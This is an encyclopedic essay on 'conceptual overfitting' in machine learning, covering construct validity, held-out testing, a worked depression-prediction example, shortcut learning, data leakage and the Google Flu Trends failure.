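# Conceptual overfitting: how models fit complex concepts to unrelated data, and why the fit breaks

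## What conceptual overfitting means

Conceptual overfitting is a failure in machine learning in which a model predicts an answer well on test data using information that has little to do with the concept the answer stands for. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) introduced the term, and one of its main examples is a model that predicts depression from the colours of photographs. In that 2017 study, researchers paid people online to fill in a depression questionnaire, used their answers to sort them into "depressed" and "healthy" groups, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colours of their Instagram pictures. The researchers concluded that the pictures contain markers of depression. A doctor diagnoses depression by interviewing the patient, reviewing their medical history and sometimes ordering physical examinations, and uses a questionnaire as one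 aid among several. The doctor does not consider the colours of the patient's photographs. The model may still have detected depression, or it may have detected some other difference between the two groups, and a good test score alone can't show which.

### Constructs, labels and held-out tests

Depression is a construct, a concept that people can't observe directly and have to infer from signs. Poverty, intelligence and political orientation are also constructs, but body height isn't. This usage comes from psychological testing, where *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

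A model learns from a label, the recorded answer that developers train it to predict, because no dataset contains a construct itself. In the Instagram study, the label was "depressed" or "healthy", based on each person's questionnaire result. Developers often call labels the "ground truth", though many labels are less certain than that term suggests. The input data are what the model predicts from, here the colours of the photos. A proxy is anything measurable that stands in for a construct, and both labels and inputs can be proxies. In this study, the questionnaire result is a proxy for depression used as the label, and photo colour is a proxy used as input.

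Long before machine learning made the problem common, Cronbach and Meehl recognized that a label can be a poor measure of the trait it stands for. In one of their examples, a psychologist wants to know whether people who count the dots in a test drawing have a trait called "compulsive rigidity", and compares the dot-counting with a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. When asked why, the psychiatrist recalls that the patient, who was otherwise easy-going, leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good or as poor a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. When the prediction and the label disagree in a case like this, either could be wrong, and both could fail to measure the trait even when they agree.

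To check a model, developers use a held-out test. They split their data, commonly into one part for training, one for making choices along the way, and one that they keep aside until the end. The model has never seen that last part, so its errors there give a fair estimate of its errors on further data of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what this procedure licenses. For a model f and n held-out examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the measured error is an average:

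R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a rule that assigns a number to the gap between a prediction and its label. Developers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the whole population that the examples came from. The measured error is a good estimate of the expected error if the held-out examples are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Each condition can be relaxed a little, but this usually requires more data.

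Both formulas contain the label Y, not depression itself. A held-out test therefore supports a conclusion about how well the model will predict questionnaire results among people recruited in the same way. Any broader conclusion needs extra assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yields the inference I. In conceptual overfitting, the unsupported assumption is usually that the label represents the construct well, or that the inputs carry information about the construct and not just about something that happens to correlate with the label.

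### How studies score their models

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 people, 100 of whom are labeled "depressed". It flags 150 people, 60 of whom have that label. Four common scores follow from these numbers.

| Score | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that match the label | 870 of 1,000, or 87% |
| Recall (also sensitivity) | Share of the people labelled depressed whom the model flags | 60 of 100, or 60% |
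| Specificity | Share of the people labelled healthy whom the model leaves alone | 810 of 900, or 90% |
| Precision | Share of the flagged people who carry the label | 60 of 150, or 40% |

Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. A model that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate here, more accurate than the model in the example, but its recall would be zero. Precision depends heavily on how common the label is. If half of the 1,000 people had the label, and recall and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag 350 people and be right about 300 of them. Precision would rise from 40% to 86%, though the model hadn't improved. A model can therefore look far better in a study whose sample is split half and half than it would in a clinic or on the street.

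Most models give each person a number, such as a probability, and developers pick a cut-off above which the number counts as a yes. A lower cut-off catches more of the people with the label but raises more false alarms. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", sums up performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the label gets a higher number than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

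When the label is a quantity, such as household wealth, studies often report explained variance, written R². It equals 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where yᵢ is the label for person i, ŷᵢ is the prediction for that person, and ȳ is the average label. A model that predicts the average for everyone scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. On held-out data, a bad model can score below 0.

All six scores compare predictions with labels, so a model can do well on every one of them and still miss the construct.

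### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure or prediction captures the construct it is said to capture. Cronbach and Meehl show when the question arises with an imagined test, X, that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation and a description of the conditions are enough to describe how well the test predicts sweaty palms. But if someone proposes that test X measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations. For example, the test might pick out students with high academic ambitions, who sweat because failing this exam matters to them.

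We need more evidence, of two kinds, to tell what the test measures. First, the test should agree with other signs of anxiety. In the example, X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how badly a student's thinking suffers under painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Second, the test should not correlate with things it isn't meant to measure. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or value orientation, which makes the academic ambition explanation hard to defend. Psychologists now call this second requirement discriminant validity, meaning that a measure of one construct shouldn't track other constructs equally well.

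Most of the problems with models like the Instagram one are of this kind. A high correlation with the label is easy to produce and report. Showing that the predictions don't correlate with rival constructs takes separate work, which an ordinary held-out test doesn't include. Some practitioners do that work. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct the variables their models predict, describes participants who used their knowledge of the field to ask how a target variable related to the construct they cared about, then checked that reasoning against predictions for individual cases.

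Discriminant validity also explains why a score can be suspiciously high, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better model. Children's performance on intelligence tests improves with age, and early test-makers chose items partly for that reason. Yet Cronbach and Meehl write that an item correlating at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren "would surely be suspect", since it would be close to a measure of age.

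Theorists still disagree about what validity is. On the oldest of the three current accounts, which goes back to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observable things, and a measure is valid if it behaves as the network predicts. The simpler but more demanding account in *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the measurement. On the third account, from the educational psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity belongs to the inference someone draws from a score, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another.

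A photo-based depression score would have to meet a different standard under each account. Under the network account, it would need to rise with clinicians' ratings and stay the same when only the season or the user's age changed. Under the causal account, it might pass in part. If low mood leads people to post darker pictures, then depression does cause some of the variation in the score, but so does everything else that darkens a picture. Under the inferential account, we would have to say what the score is for before we could judge it.

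Each account has known weaknesses. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that the causal account is hard to apply to language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for an ability such as reasoning to exist inside one, and that the inferential account offers little help in working out what a construct is. Freiesleben prefers the network account, but reports Borsboom's objection that few psychological terms have a place in a network definite enough to identify them. Some proposals combine all three, using the network to supply the meaning, causes where researchers can establish them, and the inferential account to govern use. Combining them seems sensible for the cases that matter here, which often lack several kinds of evidence at once.

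### Where the term came from

Engelmann and Nissenbaum were writing about privacy law, not psychological tests. Nissenbaum is known for a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Their chapter appears in *Conceptions of Data Protection and Privacy* (2026), an open-access book from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law that grew out of a July 2024 conference in Freiburg.

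Privacy laws in many countries give extra protection to certain types of data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, among others, and China's law adds location data and any data about children under 14. These rules protect people much less if companies can infer the protected facts from unprotected data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe a growing belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", such as sexual orientation from the shape of a face, political views from location records, or mental illness from holiday photos. They call it "privacy nihilism" when scholars accept this belief and give up on rules based on types of data.

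Their chief example of a scholar moving in this direction is the law professor Daniel Solove. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) calls the sensitive-data approach a "dead end" and argues that the law should look at harm and risk instead. "Nihilism" is a harsh name for that position, because Solove still wants regulation. His claim that most nonsensitive data give rise to sensitive inferences is also weaker than "everything from everything". Two of his complaints, that the categories are arbitrary and that their borders are blurry, don't depend on what AI can infer.

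Engelmann and Nissenbaum dispute the belief in limitless inference, arguing that its most prominent examples are weaker than they look. The models in those examples rest on what the chapter calls "norms of convenience", which developers follow when they collect data, create labels and evaluate the result. They define conceptual overfitting as the adoption of such norms, "forcing complex constructs to fit data that are conceptually under-representative or even irrelevant".

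Engelmann and Nissenbaum draw a contrast with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive to which more than 50,000 structural biologists have contributed since 1971. Each label in the archive is a protein structure that scientists had already worked out. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that AlphaFold therefore depends on decades of careful conceptual work. They see it as evidence against the claim, which enthusiasts sometimes use AlphaFold to support, that enough data and computing power make theory unnecessary. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues more generally that machine learning needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything.

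AlphaFold shows what good labels look like, but it is less clear how far its example applies to depression. A protein has a physical structure that laboratories can determine by experiment, so AlphaFold's labels were close to the real structures. Its input, the protein's sequence of amino acids, largely fixes how the protein folds, so biologists had strong reasons to expect that the structure could be predicted from it. Fifty years of better questionnaires would improve the labels for depression, but wouldn't add any information about depression to the colours of a photograph.

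Even if the argument succeeds completely, the old laws are still inadequate, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede. A list of protected data types fails once a few unlisted types reveal the same facts, which doesn't require that everything can be inferred from everything. They write that AI's power of inference "poses unprecedented challenges to privacy regulation", and that adding more data types to the list would be a stopgap. They want the law to consider whole flows of information, which contextual integrity describes by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, its type, and the conditions under which it passes. American health-privacy rules already work partly this way, by specifying who may receive medical information and what they may do with it.

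More recent work suggests the concession is right. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) tested PRIVA-SEE, a system that uses AI to draw inferences from smartphone data, and had participants rate the results. Medical conditions accounted for 8.5% of the inferences and mental health conditions for 2.6%. Some were wrong, but PRIVA-SEE's inferences were often more accurate and more specific than the existing advertising industry's. The health inferences included guesses at diagnoses, medications and doctors' names. These guesses presumably draw on data that has a lot to do with illness, so they are not evidence for "everything from everything", but they are still a serious privacy problem. In *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) point out that the GDPR's protections date from a time when someone had to collect sensitive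 data on purpose, whereas AI systems can now infer it without being asked.

### A habit of developers or a property of a model

Engelmann and Nissenbaum use their term "conceptual overfitting" in more than one way. They define it as a practice in which developers adopt convenient norms. They also describe it as "the reluctance of developers and practitioners" to examine the assumptions behind their constructs. Elsewhere they write of "models that conceptually overfit", which makes it a property of the finished model.

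The difference matters because a team's habits don't determine what its model responds to. A careless team might use every variable it has and happen to include one that tracks the construct, while a careful team with a theory and a clinician on staff might still build a model that responds to something else. Interviews or project records could reveal the habit, but finding out what the model responds to requires testing it.

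The term is new and hardly anyone has taken it up, so wider usage doesn't settle the question. Searches of preprint servers and the web up to December 2026 found copies of the chapter's abstract and almost nothing else. From here on, "conceptual overfitting" means the property a model has when it is meant to capture a construct but was fitted to data that represent that construct poorly or not at all, so that good test scores don't show that the model captured it. "Norms of convenience", the chapter's other phrase, refers to the developers' habits.

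Even in this narrower sense, whether a model conceptually overfits depends on what people claim it does. A held-out test can support the claim that a model predicts scores on a depression questionnaire among people recruited online. The claim that the model detects depression needs much more evidence. Engelmann and Nissenbaum mention American insurers who set premiums partly by credit score. Such an insurer can say that the correlation is all it needs, because it doesn't claim to measure how carefully its customers drive. That doesn't settle whether the practice is fair to them.

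The definition doesn't say how to tell whether data are "conceptually irrelevant". Engelmann and Nissenbaum want developers to commit to assumptions about the construct before they collect any data. That would stop a lot of fishing for correlations, but as a general rule it fits poorly with the history of measurement. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first knew temperature as how hot a thing felt. A rising column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of that, but it did correlate with felt heat. Observers agreed on the readings, which also made other regularities clearer, such as samples of the same material melting at nearly the same temperature. By the time the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, much later, the thermometer had replaced the sense of touch it was first checked against.

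So an input can't be ruled out just because it looks odd, and the theory may come after the correlation. But the thermometer went through a long series of further checks before the theory came, and the photo colours so far have not.

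## How it differs from ordinary overfitting

Engelmann and Nissenbaum borrowed the word "overfitting", which already had a settled meaning, and they don't explain how their use differs from it. In the ordinary sense, an overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training sample, so it does well on the examples it has seen and worse on new ones from the same source. Developers have good tools for finding and fixing this. A conceptually overfitted model can pass all of those checks, because they only compare its predictions with more labels from the same source.

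### Three gaps

A model's performance can drop at three points between fitting its training data and capturing a construct. R_A(f) is the expected error of model f in context A, where a context is the population, place, time and collection method that data come from.

- The sample gap, R_A(f) − R̂_train(f), is the difference between the expected error on new examples from context A and the error on the training examples.
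- The context gap, R_B(f) − R_A(f), is the difference between the expected error in another context, B, and the expected error in A.
- The label gap, E[ℓ(f(X), C)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the difference between the error on the construct C and the error on the label Y. Nobody can calculate it directly, because no dataset contains C.

Ordinary overfitting is a large sample gap. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) explains it by splitting prediction error into two parts. Squared bias measures how far off the predictions are on average, and variance measures how much they would change with a different sample. An overfitted model has high variance. More data reduces variance, and so does regularization, which penalizes complicated or extreme solutions but adds some bias. Cross-validation helps developers choose between models. They split the data into, say, five parts, train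 on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test.

As a model gains parameters, its error on new data often falls, then rises until the model has about as many parameters as training examples, and then falls again. A neural network with far more parameters than examples can therefore have a small sample gap.

Regularization, cross-validation and collecting more data from context A all use input-label pairs from that context. Two worlds could produce identical data in context A but differ in what happens in context B, or in how well the label represents the construct. Any procedure that uses only data from A will produce the same model and score in both worlds, so we can't use it to determine which one we are in.

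Closing the sample gap can take a model further from the phenomenon. Del Giudice points out that regularized models are deliberately biased, and that a variable may improve a prediction merely because researchers measured it with less error than the others. For example, a computer can measure a photo's colour almost perfectly, while anything closer to a person's mood is much harder to record.

### A worked example

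Suppose developers want to detect depression, and half the people in their data are labeled "depressed". The model has two yes-or-no inputs. One is an unrelated cue, such as whether a person's photos are dark, which matches the label for 85% of people in context A. The other is a real sign of depression, such as unusually slow speech, which matches the label for 70%. Among people with the same label, the two inputs are independent.

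Out of 1,000 people, both inputs match the label for 595, only the cue matches for 255, only the sign matches for 105, and neither matches for 45. The choice of rule matters only when the inputs differ, which happens for 360 people, and the cue matches the label for 255 of them. So the best possible rule in context A is to follow the cue and ignore the sign. This rule is correct for 595 + 255 = 850 people, or 85%.

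The cue rule scores about 85% on both the training data and new people, so it isn't overfitted in the ordinary sense. A model that memorized each person's name and label would score 100% on the training data but about 50% on new people, and a held-out test would immediately reveal the overfitting.

In context B, a dark filter is in fashion and dark photos match the label only 50% of the time. The same model scores 50% there, no better than chance, although slow speech still matches the label for 70% of people. If dark photos match the label only 30% of the time, the model scores 30%, and reversing all its answers would make them more accurate.

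A larger sample from A wouldn't have revealed the problem. With 1,000 test examples, the 95% margin of error around the 85% score is about 2.2 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.2. Cross-validation would give roughly 85% in every round. Regularization might make the problem worse, because a penalty on the number of inputs would remove the sign first.

Data from elsewhere would help. Suppose the developers trained on equal numbers of people from A and from the version of B where the cue matches half the time, with nothing in the data to show who came from where. The cue would match the label for 67.5% of the combined sample and the sign for 70%, so the best rule would follow the sign. The sign becomes the better predictor once A supplies less than about 57% of the examples. The new model would score 70% in both contexts. But on a held-out test from A, it would score 15 points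 lower than the old model, and a developer who chose by that test would reject it.

So far we have taken the label as the truth. Suppose instead that it is right about depression for 80% of people, and that the cue carries no information about depression beyond what the label carries. The cue model is right about depression when it matches a correct label or contradicts a wrong one:

0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71

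The model that scored 85% is right about depression only 71% of the time. If slow speech, the sign, is connected to the label only through depression, the rate s at which it matches depression satisfies 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.7, so s is about 83%. The sign is therefore 15 points behind the cue on the held-out test but 12 points ahead of it on depression, even though the context is the same. The table assumes that the label is equally accurate everywhere.

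| Context | Cue model: right about label | Cue model: right about depression | Sign model: right about label | Sign model: right about depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cue matches label 85% | 85% | 71% | 70% | 83% |
| B, cue matches label 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 83% |
| B, cue matches label 30% | 30% | 38% | 70% | 83% |

The figure of 71% depends on the model's errors being unrelated to the label's errors. Without that assumption, a model that scores 85% on this label could be right about depression for anywhere between 65% and 95% of people. The figure is 95% if the model differs from the label only where the label is wrong, and so corrects the questionnaire's errors, and 65% if it differs only where the label is right. The held-out score is 85% in all these cases, so a large label error doesn't prove that the model is bad, but it leaves us unable to tell from the score how good the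 model is.

Labels like this also turn up outside psychology. In an example from *Measurement as Bricolage*, a data scientist predicts the cost of patients' medical care as a proxy for how much care they need. A patient who needs a doctor but can't get to one costs very little, so even a model that predicted costs perfectly would count that patient as healthy.

### Leakage, shortcut learning and distribution shift

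Researchers already have names for several related problems. One is data leakage, a flaw in the test itself. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between inputs and label that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. In the simplest cases, the same examples appear in both the training set and the test set, or researchers choose their input variables by looking at all the data. They found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, correcting the errors eliminated complex models' apparent advantage over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

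The cue model has no leakage of this simple kind, because 85% is a correct estimate of its performance in context A. But Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage also include the use of inputs that the model shouldn't have. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Drug use is conceptually relevant to high blood pressure. The problem is that either the model won't have that information about a new patient, or the prediction is trivial.

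Another type of leakage occurs when the test set doesn't come from the population the researchers make claims about. A study that tests its model on paid online workers but reports a result about depressed people in general has this type of leakage, and may have conceptual overfitting as well. Kapoor and Narayanan treat a label that is a poor proxy as a data quality problem, not leakage, so the label gap mostly falls outside their scheme.

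Shortcut learning is closer to conceptual overfitting than ordinary overfitting is. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort the rules a model might learn by which tests they pass. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails a held-out test, a shortcut passes the held-out test but fails on systematically different data, and the intended rule passes both tests. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network passed the held-out test but dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) expresses this failure as L_out(θ_s) ≫ L_out(θ*), meaning that the shortcut solution θ_s has a far larger error than a good solution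 θ* on data from a different distribution.

Bigger datasets don't get rid of shortcuts, according to Geirhos and colleagues. Cows usually stand on grass, so a model can learn to identify cows by the grass, however many photographs it trains on. Animals take shortcuts too. In one experiment, rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze despite their poor colour vision, but they were smelling the paint.

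Many conceptually overfitted models rely on a shortcut, such as the dark photos in the worked example, but either failure can occur without the other. The cow classifier relies on a shortcut but has almost no label gap, because a photograph labelled "cow" clearly shows a cow. A depression model could have the reverse problem if it used only real signs of depression but learned to predict the results of a bad questionnaire. An unrelated cue that kept its link with the label in every context would never fail a test on new data, so it wouldn't count as a shortcut under Geirhos and colleagues' definition. A model that relied on that cue still wouldn't have captured depression.

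Distribution shift is a change in the data between contexts, and isn't a fault in the model. A model that uses a real sign, such as slow speech, can still lose accuracy if many people in a new context speak slowly for some other reason. A conceptually overfitted model may keep its high scores for years if no shift occurs.

"Spurious correlation" is the loosest of these terms. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 200 papers and found four common reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it doesn't generalize, no human would use it, or it does harm. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal but arises by chance or from a third variable. These two origins call for different remedies. If the phase of the moon happens to correlate with air pollution in one sample, a new sample will correct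 the mistake. But the tidal range and the brightness of the night correlate because the moon affects both, so a new sample will confirm the correlation. Someone could even use the brightness of the night to predict the tides fairly well.

### Predictions that reversed

Psychologists have begun to predict people's judgments from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested this method on descriptions of 777 diseases that participants in an earlier study had rated for severity. For a random third of the diseases, held out from fitting, the predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.7, close to the 0.725 of the original study.

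Then they held out either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated third of diseases and trained on the rest. The average trend in the predictions reversed. When they held out the middle third, the averages were about right, but the correlation within that group disappeared. Cross-validation with random splits had not shown any of this, because a random split nearly always leaves similar diseases with similar ratings in the training data.

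Some of this would happen to a good model too. Correlations shrink when the range of outcomes is narrow, and a regression trained without very high ratings has little basis for predicting them. The test also uses a single study, so it shows how the method extrapolates, not how well it works on new people. The reversal is harder to explain this way, because a model that had learned what makes a disease severe should at least have ranked the groups correctly.

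Their analysis of brain scans is more convincing. Each participant had made 150 choices in a scanner, and Schlegelmilch and Dome predicted the activity in each brain region from text that gave only the trial number, such as "This is trial 1". The median correlation on randomly held-out trials was about 0.6, although a trial number contains no information about what the person saw or chose. The prediction works because brain activity changes gradually, so trial 41 resembles trials 40 and 42, which were probably in the training data. When Schlegelmilch and Dome instead held out the trials with the highest activity, the correlation fell to zero. This case also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account of leakage, which covers test examples that aren't independent of the training examples.

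Schlegelmilch and Dome propose an "SD score" to detect such failures. It is the total distance between predictions and data when the model hasn't trained on the cases in question, divided by the same distance when it has. A score of 1 means that the predictions fit equally well either way, and a higher score means that they fit worse without that training. Ordinary overfitting also raises the score, so the score alone can't distinguish it from extrapolation failure. Comparing the score for a random split with the score for a systematic one can, and Schlegelmilch and Dome report both.

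### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, a service launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels from web searches, had several of these problems. Its label was the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published weekly with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's estimates took about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how the team chose the searches. They took weekly counts of the 50 million most common queries in the United States and used no prior knowledge about flu. They tested every query separately in each of nine regions, fitting 450 million models in all. In each region they trained on 96 weeks and tested on 32, rotating through four splits, then ranked the queries by their average performance on the held-out weeks. Adding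 together the top 45 queries gave the best results. The final model had one input, Q, the share of all searches that used those queries:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the percentage of visits for flu-like illness, logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), and ε is the error. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures on 42 later weeks that the team had not used in any earlier step.

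With 50 million candidate queries and only 128 weeks of data per region, some were bound to match by luck. Requiring a match in nine regions removed many of them, but it couldn't remove queries that followed the season, because winter comes to all nine regions at once. "High school basketball" made the top 100, and performance dropped steeply when the team added query 81, "oscar nominations". Of the queries ranked from 46 to 100, 19 were unrelated to flu.

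None of the 45 queries in the model seemed entirely unrelated to flu. This reassured Ginsberg and colleagues, who had reasoned that such queries among the top scorers would make the selection method suspect. Reading the queries is a rough check of conceptual relevance, and most of today's models don't offer anything as easy to inspect. But a query about illness can still score well largely because people search for it more in winter, and every season in the data, including the held-out one, was an ordinary winter flu season.

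In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, reached the United States. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures fell to 0.29 between late March and early August. The team, from Google and the CDC, had taken the good result on the held-out season as a sign that they weren't overfitting, and in the ordinary sense they may have been right. But 48% of the model's search volume concerned flu complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms, and people made fewer of those searches during the pandemic than the old relationship implied. The query "symptoms of flu" still tracked the CDC's figures closely.

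The relationship between the label and flu may also have changed. The CDC's percentage depends on how many sick people go to the doctor, and Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild illness were more likely to go in the first weeks of the pandemic. Other infections also cause flu-like symptoms, so even a perfect prediction of that percentage wouldn't be a perfect measure of flu.

An independent check, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013), found a larger failure. By its calculation, the model had captured about 3% of the excess illness in the spring wave. The model's R² against national figures was 0.91 over the period used for fitting and 0.64 in later use. The paper also reports an R² of 0.91 within the spring wave, which is hard to reconcile with Cook and colleagues' 0.29. Cook and colleagues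 left out two weeks of intense media coverage, which may account for part of the difference. Even a high R² doesn't rule out a large underestimate, because estimates can rise and fall with the true figures and still be far too low.

Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with about 160 queries, and searches about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69% of its search volume. The new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with the spring wave, but this was a weak test because those months were in its training data. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 6.1%. Olson and colleagues found that it overestimated the season's excess illness by a factor of 2.68, although its R² for that season was 0.90.

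In the second failure, the inputs were closely related to flu, but the relationship between searching and being ill had changed. The model now used searches for flu symptoms, which were more relevant than the queries they replaced. News coverage is one explanation for the change, since healthy people look up flu when they read about it. Outside researchers who examined the record in 2014 thought Google's own changes to its search engine were a more likely cause, because the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google had started suggesting related searches, and had begun listing possible diagnoses when someone typed in a symptom. Both could raise the number of flu searches even if no more people were ill.

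The same researchers concluded that the original model had detected winter as well as flu, and that even with a huge quantity of data, people still need to ask what the data measure. By then a projection from CDC figures that were already weeks old was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, with a mean absolute error of 0.311 percentage points against 0.486. When the researchers combined the two sources, the error fell to 0.232, so the searches did contain information that the old CDC figures lacked. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on tools for tracking outbreaks.

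## How developers come to use convenient data and labels

Google built Flu Trends from existing data: its own search logs and the CDC's figures. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that such convenience can shape a whole project. In their account, developers collect whatever data are easy to get, attach labels that are easy to make, and judge the model by its accuracy because accuracy is easy to report. They argue mainly from examples, but other researchers have studied these choices through interviews with data scientists and an experiment.

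### Data, labels and scores

Engelmann and Nissenbaum compare data collection to the story of a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a free copy of a large part of the web. Scraping software takes little skill to use, and data brokers sell personal records from many sources. Companies also keep data they have no use for yet because they fear falling behind. Teaching may reinforce the habit of collecting whatever data is available. In a 2024 study of introductory AI courses on YouTube, Engelmann and three colleagues found that most courses overemphasized large datasets and neglected data quality.

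A typical project of this kind infers political orientation from social media. Developers find users who state their party on their profiles and use the stated party as the label, so nobody has to label the data separately. They collect everything else visible on the profiles, such as likes and number of friends, and train a model to predict the party from it. Then they apply the model to users who haven't stated a party.

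Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that nobody explained beforehand why such data should be related to politics. That objection is too strong for some of the data, since liking a politician's page is obviously evidence of someone's politics. The bigger problem may be generalizing from users who announce their party to users who don't. Those who announce it are probably more partisan and like more political pages, so a held-out test containing only them doesn't measure how well the model works on everyone else.

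When the data come without labels, developers often pay an annotation company to add them. For example, the company may give its workers a fixed list of races, including "Ambiguous", and ask them to assign one to each person in a set of photographs. The workers disagree, partly because their backgrounds affect how they see each face. The company retrains some of them and usually settles the remaining disputes by majority vote. Only the winning answer is recorded, so the model is trained on the same label whether the vote was three to two or five to zero.

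Majority voting reduces random errors. If five annotators answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But when annotators share a misconception, voting makes the labels less accurate. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time on some type of case, the majority is right about 32% of the time. For a question like a person's race, which may have no single right answer, it isn't clear what these percentages would mean.

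Questionnaires are another convenient source of labels. Many are free to download, and their scoring rules turn answers into a category. Developers use them in place of diagnoses, as in the Instagram study of depression.

The last stage is evaluation. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that no one, themselves included, seems able to say what accuracy is high enough. Without a theory of the construct, developers can only compare their score with earlier models' scores on the same data. Abeba Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 highly cited machine learning papers in 2022 and found that researchers usually tested generalization with easily available datasets they had picked themselves.

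Engelmann and Nissenbaum also call the choice of cut-off in conceptually overfitted models essentially arbitrary. But developers can derive one from how bad each kind of mistake is, without any theory of the construct. If missing a patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a clinic should flag everyone whose probability of illness is above 10%. However, the model estimates the probability of the label, so the calculation only works if the label matches the illness.

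### Proxy hopping

Developers sometimes infer a construct from something already inferred from other data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this "proxy hopping". Their example is *Smartphone accelerometer data used for detecting human emotions* (Olsen and Torresen, 2016). An accelerometer detects how a phone is moving. As Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe the study, a model first infers a type of movement, such as walking or running, from the accelerometer's signal, and then infers an emotion from the type of movement. Each step needs its own labels. For the first, participants perform a known movement while an app records the signal, and for the second, they fill in a questionnaire about how they feel.

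The study's abstract describes a simpler design. Participants carried their phones in a pocket while walking in everyday life. An Android app recorded the accelerometer signal and occasionally asked them to rate their emotional state on two scales, pleasantness and arousal (how activated a person feels). Olsen and Torresen trained three types of classifier on these data and reported recognition rates of 75% for arousal and 51% for pleasantness. The abstract mentions only one type of movement, walking, and no separate step in which a model infers it, so the study as described there is a poor example of proxy hopping.

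It isn't a clear case of irrelevant data either, because we would expect an activated person to walk differently from a sluggish one. Consistent with that, arousal was easier to predict than pleasantness. Whether the 51% accuracy for pleasantness is better than guessing depends on how many levels the classifiers had to choose between. If the levels were equally common, chance would be 50% with two levels and 33% with three. Even the arousal result may lack discriminant validity, because someone who is late for a bus also walks fast.

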